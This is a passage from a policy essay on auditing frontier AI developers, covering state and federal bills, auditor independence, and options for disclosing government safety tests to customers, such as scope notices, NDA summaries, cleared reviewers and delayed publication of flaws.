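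Illinois auditors will check whether a developer follows the law and its own safety framework, not whether its model is safe. The state might not see what the developer redacts, because no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

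The federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members introduced in July, would go further for the largest developers. A government-licensed "independent verification organisation" would judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate and report at least every six months. If it found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the government and the developer. Federal officials could read the unredacted reports and challenge excessive redactions in the public copies. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

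Under these proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their auditors, as cloud companies do under FedRAMP. Illinois and the House bill both forbid payments that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor would still know that it could lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this arrangement rewards lenient auditors, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged a risk. That would bring AI customers a little closer to the position of bank depositors, although an insurer might struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

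The House bill also shields licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. This might bring more firms into the market, but a careless one would have little to fear except losing its licence. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, using standards that the government approves. They also want someone other than the developer to pay for level 3 audits.

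Critics also question whether the plans are practical. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, which includes outside audits, depends on prerequisites OpenAI did not state. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* called OpenAI's version the weakest of the three it compared, because developers would hire auditors that no government had licensed. Fathom backs licensed auditors and helped promote California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The bill failed, but Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verification organisations.

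Some in the industry think the House plan demands too much. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes criticism of the plan's "aggressive auditing regime". Large developers might welcome expensive audits that smaller rivals can't afford. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* suggests limiting audits to the developers that spend the most, and checking auditors' results against those of CAISI, UK AISI and paid bug hunters.

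### A public statement of scope and version

The simplest way to disclose part of a government review would be to publish a short notice when the model goes on sale:

> CAISI tested version 3.1 of this model from 4 to 15 May, with its safeguards on and off. The tests covered cyber misuse and resistance to hidden instructions, but not medical accuracy. CAISI does not approve models.

The notice contains no results, so it would help attackers very little. The hospital group could have used it to check whether the review was relevant to patient messages and whether vendor A's product used the version reviewed. The developer would need to add a line to the notice when it changed the model or safeguards. Some customers would still mistake the notice for an endorsement, and the FDIC is cautious about its supplier examinations for the same reason. That risk seems smaller than the risk of letting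 salespeople describe the review. The NSA might have to describe a classified test only as "cyber capabilities", which the executive order has already made public.

### A summary for customers under NDA

A confidential summary could cover the weaknesses that affect customers and how to use the product safely. It could include a warning not to let the model open email attachments, for example, much as a SOC 2 report lists the customer's own duties. The summary should go to serious prospective customers as well as existing ones. Otherwise, prospective customers would have the same problem as a bank choosing a supplier.

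CAISI would have to agree to this in its testing contract, because the customer's NDA can't release the developer from a promise to the government. The summary would probably leak if thousands of people received it, so it should leave out anything dangerous. It might be better to send a fuller version only to software vendors and their testers, as the smart-card scheme does, and let them pass simple instructions to hospitals. The NDA should also let a hospital warn others about an immediate danger to patients.

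### Review by cleared representatives

A few experts with security clearances could read classified findings on behalf of many buyers. Britain tried something similar with Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied equipment to British phone networks. From 2010, staff with security clearances examined Huawei's products and source code at a centre the company paid for. A board that included government officials and representatives of British phone companies later oversaw the centre and published yearly reports.

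The board was willing to publish bad news. In 2019 it reported that it could give only "limited assurance" that the long-term risks were manageable. The centre had struggled to confirm that the source code it inspected matched the software running in customers' equipment. Reviewers of an AI model would need to do the same kind of check.

For AI, experts with security clearances could work for a hospital association, read an NSA assessment and advise member hospitals whether to restrict a model's use. They couldn't explain why, and even the advice might need government approval. Such a group would be slow and expensive to set up, and the NSA might not accept that a hospital association needs to know. Large banks could more easily supply experts, so the scheme would need public funding or shared fees to avoid widening the banks' advantage. It makes sense only for classified findings that directly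 affect customers' safety.

### Delayed publication

Evaluators could publish an unclassified flaw once the developer repairs it, or after a fixed period. Publication would inform every customer, including those too small to negotiate an NDA. Over several years, buyers could also see which developers repair flaws quickly.

Project Zero's 90-day limit may be too long for AI, though. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after that. A report published 90 days after either of the first two launches would have come out after the next version. It could still help a hospital whose vendor hadn't upgraded, but a buyer choosing a model would often be reading about the previous one. A limit of 30 to 45 days would be more useful, with working attack instructions left out for as long as they remain dangerous.

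Some repairs will take longer, and the developer shouldn't decide which ones. The House bill's procedure for disputed redactions could be adapted for this. A federal official would look at the unredacted finding and rule within 30 days on whether it should stay secret.
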